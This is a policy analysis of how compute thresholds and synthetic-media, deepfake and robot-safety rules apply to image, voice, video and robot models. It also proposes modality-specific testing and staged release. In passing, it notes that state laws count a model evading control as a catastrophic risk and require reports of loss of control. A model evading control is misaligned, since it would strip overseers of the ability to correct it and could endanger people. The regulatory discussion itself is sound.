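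A model over the threshold doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of tasks. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10²⁴ operations just to read text aloud, compose songs or make sound effects. A voice-cloning model such as F5R-TTS would probably fall outside for the same reason. The usual criterion's list of outputs doesn't include robot movements, although an unusually general model can count without meeting that criterion.

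The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations and another 126 that might have been. Below 10²⁵ operations, developers' duties are mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free open-source models are exempt from much of this paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Developers must evaluate systemic risks if their model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, or if the Commission designates a smaller model because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

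The three US states use almost the same definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that were trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations, are designed for general output and can be adapted to many tasks. New York's original bill also required computing costs above $100 million, but the final version covers the same models as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed that version on 27 March 2026. Registration for large developers has since opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois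 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three states' rules mention modalities. Developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists "supported output modalities" among its required contents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same item. This item covers the modalities a model can produce but doesn't show which of them the developer tested.

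Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. California defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. A fake video of an actor or a sexualised photograph of a classmate falls far outside this definition.

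These laws require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A single injury caused by a robot could therefore require a report if a frontier model was controlling the robot. The laws would not require a report if a smaller, dedicated robot model caused the same injury.

### Where other models fall

Developers can estimate training computation from the hardware they used:

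$$C=N\times L\times H\times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the training time in seconds, $H$ is each chip's maximum speed and $U$ is the share of that speed actually used. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with 1 billion parameters, trained for a total of 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% use, the calculation is

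$$200{,}000\times3{,}600\times(3\times10^{14})\times0.5=1.08\times10^{23}$$

The generator is just above the EU's lower threshold. If the chips had averaged 40% of their top speed, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10²², just below it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same generator. Even if the rules cover the generator, they don't require its developer to evaluate systemic risks. That duty would begin at about 93 times as much training compute, and the state laws would apply only at more than 900 times as much.

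Speech generators can need much less training compute. F5-TTS, the model that Sun and colleagues altered, took a little over a week to train on eight A100 chips, according to its developers. At the same speed and usage, that comes to slightly under 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's lower threshold. A model can therefore learn to imitate voices convincingly without coming near any of these thresholds.

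Training OpenVLA, the robot model, on robot data took about 21,500 A100-hours, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. Its language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens. The Commission suggests estimating a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations for this model. The total, about 9.6 × 10²², is just below the 10²³ threshold, but crossing it would probably make no difference because OpenVLA produces movements.

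It is harder to tell whether video generators reach 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which evaluation becomes compulsory, because companies rarely publish enough information. LongCat-Video has 13.6 billion parameters, so by the language-model formula it would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach that level. The largest training set among the Commission's small language-model examples has 36 trillion. The formula underestimates the computation needed to process long videos, and the biggest commercial generators may well exceed 10²⁵. But an open generator can be good enough to cause harm while remaining well below that level.

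If a general model's total training compute exceeds a threshold, the law applies to the whole model, including any ability to draw, speak or control a robot.

### Why new training techniques seldom trigger new duties

The states count computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards their thresholds. The EU also counts it when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, though developers can leave out the computation used to train a reward model. But post-training usually uses so little computation that it rarely changes a model's legal status.

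The same is true when somebody else modifies the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the image generator above, that threshold would be about 67,000 hours on an A100. Majumder and colleagues' DPO training for sound took about seven GPU-hours. A team can download a generator, apply DPO or GRPO and release the result without taking on these duties, even if the training greatly changes what the model can do.

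The Commission chose a high limit so that small developers could build on existing models. The original developer must keep its own documentation up to date and, above 10²⁵ FLOP, assess risks after every change. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but lets large developers describe in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

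### Rules for synthetic media

Several newer laws apply to the output itself, whatever the size of the model.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Synthetic text, images, sound and video | Developers add a mark that software can detect | New systems since 2 August 2026; older ones since 2 December |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Realistic images, video and sound of identifiable people | No supply or use of tools that make them without consent | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
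| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | Criminal penalties; platforms remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | Penalties since May 2025; platform duty since May 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Synthetic text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | Labels people can notice, plus hidden ones in the file | Apply since 1 September 2025 |

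The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content applies to small speech generators that the frontier laws don't cover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave developers of existing systems four extra months to comply, until 2 December. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that they used it. According to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible.

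The duty for new systems took effect three years after Google announced its SynthID watermark for images, so here the law came after a working safeguard. A mark can show that software made a recording, but not whether the person whose voice it imitates consented. It also does little to help someone who receives a fake phone call and cannot check it.

The new EU ban deals with consent more directly, covering tools intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers a general-purpose generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. These precautions could include removing training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and responding to reports of misuse. They must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so developers will need to test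 their precautions.

The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate body parts or sexually explicit activity, which is narrower than the public debate over Grok might suggest. It would usually not cover an edit that puts a real woman in a bikini, although the block X announced after the scandal does cover revealing clothing.

A parallel ban on child sexual abuse material removes one possible obstacle to safety testing in some countries. It allows evaluators to red-team a generator to check whether it complies with the ban, but only where national law provides a suitable defence.

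The US Take It Down Act covers publication, so it can get an image removed but doesn't require the generator's developer to prevent more like it. China regulates both generators and platforms, and requires platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels. Neither country's rules include a test of whether a generator's safeguards work.

### Robots

In Europe, robots come mainly under product-safety law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive in January 2027, sets safety requirements for machines with or without AI. Lawmakers had planned to apply the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems to AI in machinery too, but in July 2026 they moved those duties into the machinery rules to avoid overlap. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, on matters such as risk management and human oversight, to apply by 2 August 2028.

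Robot makers still have safety duties until then. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full, but that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. Such standards translate a general legal duty into specific engineering tests. In the meantime, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act, once those exist.

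The older standards for industrial robots, which limit force and speed, also fit humanoids imperfectly. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safer, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright and could fall on someone without it. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance.

Feng and colleagues argue that software that checks text for harmful content can't verify whether a robot's movement is safe for its hardware and surroundings. Conversely, a humanoid standard that covered only falls and force would miss dangerous tasks that the robot performs gently.

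### What driverless cars have that other robots lack

Regulators have more tools for driverless cars than for most robots. California requires permits to test and operate the cars, and US federal regulators collect crash reports and oversee recalls.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, faced several of these tools in 2026. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one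 of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

According to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, covered in the same Fortune article, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The sample is large, but the analysis comes from the company and depends on a fair match between the human and driverless trips. The result is consistent with the freeway ban, since a car can be much safer than people on average and still mishandle road closures. Because permits can be limited to certain roads, California could restrict freeway driving and leave the rest of the service running.

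Some of this would work for general-purpose robots. Regulators can already order recalls of many dangerous products, and they could require robot companies to report injuries and hours of use. They could allow a robot in fenced factory areas before permitting it in homes. Public reports would be especially useful. US regulators publish much of the data on driverless crashes, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York will exempt AI incident reports from its public records law. California does the same.

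A crash rate is harder to copy for household robots. For cars, miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, and there are decades of data on human drivers. A household robot might cook, lift an elderly person and tidy up toys. Each task has different dangers, and there are few records of how often people cause injuries doing the same work.

Showing that injuries are rare also takes many hours of use. If a fleet works a total of 3 million hours without injuring anyone, its makers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one injury per million hours. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need just over a year to collect that evidence, and a major software update partway through would make the earlier hours less relevant.

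### Options for closing the gaps

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish which modalities they tested. The state laws already require a list of the kinds of output a model supports. For each kind, developers could add the name of the test, the number of cases, who or what judged them, and the result. Even an entry such as "imitation of real people: not tested" would be useful to buyers of a voice generator.

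A developer could appear safe by passing a flawed test, such as MSSBench, whose picture sizes give away the answers. But publishing the method makes such flaws easier to find, and an undisclosed test may be just as flawed. Regulators should therefore treat the statement as a record of what the developer did, not as a safety certificate.

Public funding could help create missing tests, starting with one for imitation of real voices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts, found gaps in evaluation across modalities and little incentive to build tests for the public interest. It recommends funding wider sets of tests that cover several modalities. A voice test could measure how closely a model imitates the voices of consenting adults and how often its safeguards block the imitation.

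Developers may train on any public test until its score means little, so the institute suggests that governments keep some test material secret. That requires skilled public staff and regular replacement of the material, which a single research grant would not cover. Such a test would still be a better use of public money than another general test of harmful text, because companies have less reason to pay for a test of harm to people who aren't their customers.

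A stricter option would require a fresh evaluation when a developer adds a training technique or a new kind of output. Testing again after reinforcement learning makes sense because, in Zhang and colleagues' simulated homes, training a robot only for success tripled its safety cost on the hardest task. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that even small changes to a model can override its safety features.

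Developers change their models constantly, so a full evaluation after each change would be slow and could discourage them from fixing faults. Small teams would suffer most. A better rule would require full testing for a new output type and a short test after other major training, regardless of the technique used. If the results got worse, the rule would require more testing.

A short test need not be very expensive. With 1,000 generated videos, evaluators could measure a harm rate like Seedance 2.0's 34% to within about 3 percentage points. If three people each spent a minute on every video, the review would take 50 hours of work. But more than a third of such tests would miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 videos, so developers would need targeted tests for rare, severe harms. Robot tests would cost more, although teams could run many of them in simulation first.

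Staged release would give developers time to find problems that testing misses. They could start with a small group of users, then add more users and riskier features as the evidence improves. Limiting the number of users isn't always enough, as Sora 2's rapid spread despite its invitation system showed, so developers could also limit features at launch. A video service could launch without uploads of real faces, and a speech service with only preset voices.

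This option is hardest on small groups that publish model weights. They may not be able to afford an online service, and they can't withdraw the weights once published. A compulsory delay could also protect large companies from competition. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by limiting the requirement to products with many users or particularly dangerous abilities, and by letting small teams share weights with selected testers first. A delay of a few months may be justified for an open voice-cloning model, because a later fix won't reach every copy, but it probably isn't for an image sharpener.

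For robots, each stage should also have a physical boundary. A company could first run its robots in areas closed to the public, then in workplaces with trained staff, and in homes only after reporting enough hours of safe use. This would delay useful products, including robots that could help disabled people live independently. To reduce the delay, regulators could approve single tasks, such as fetching objects, before approving a robot for everything it can do.
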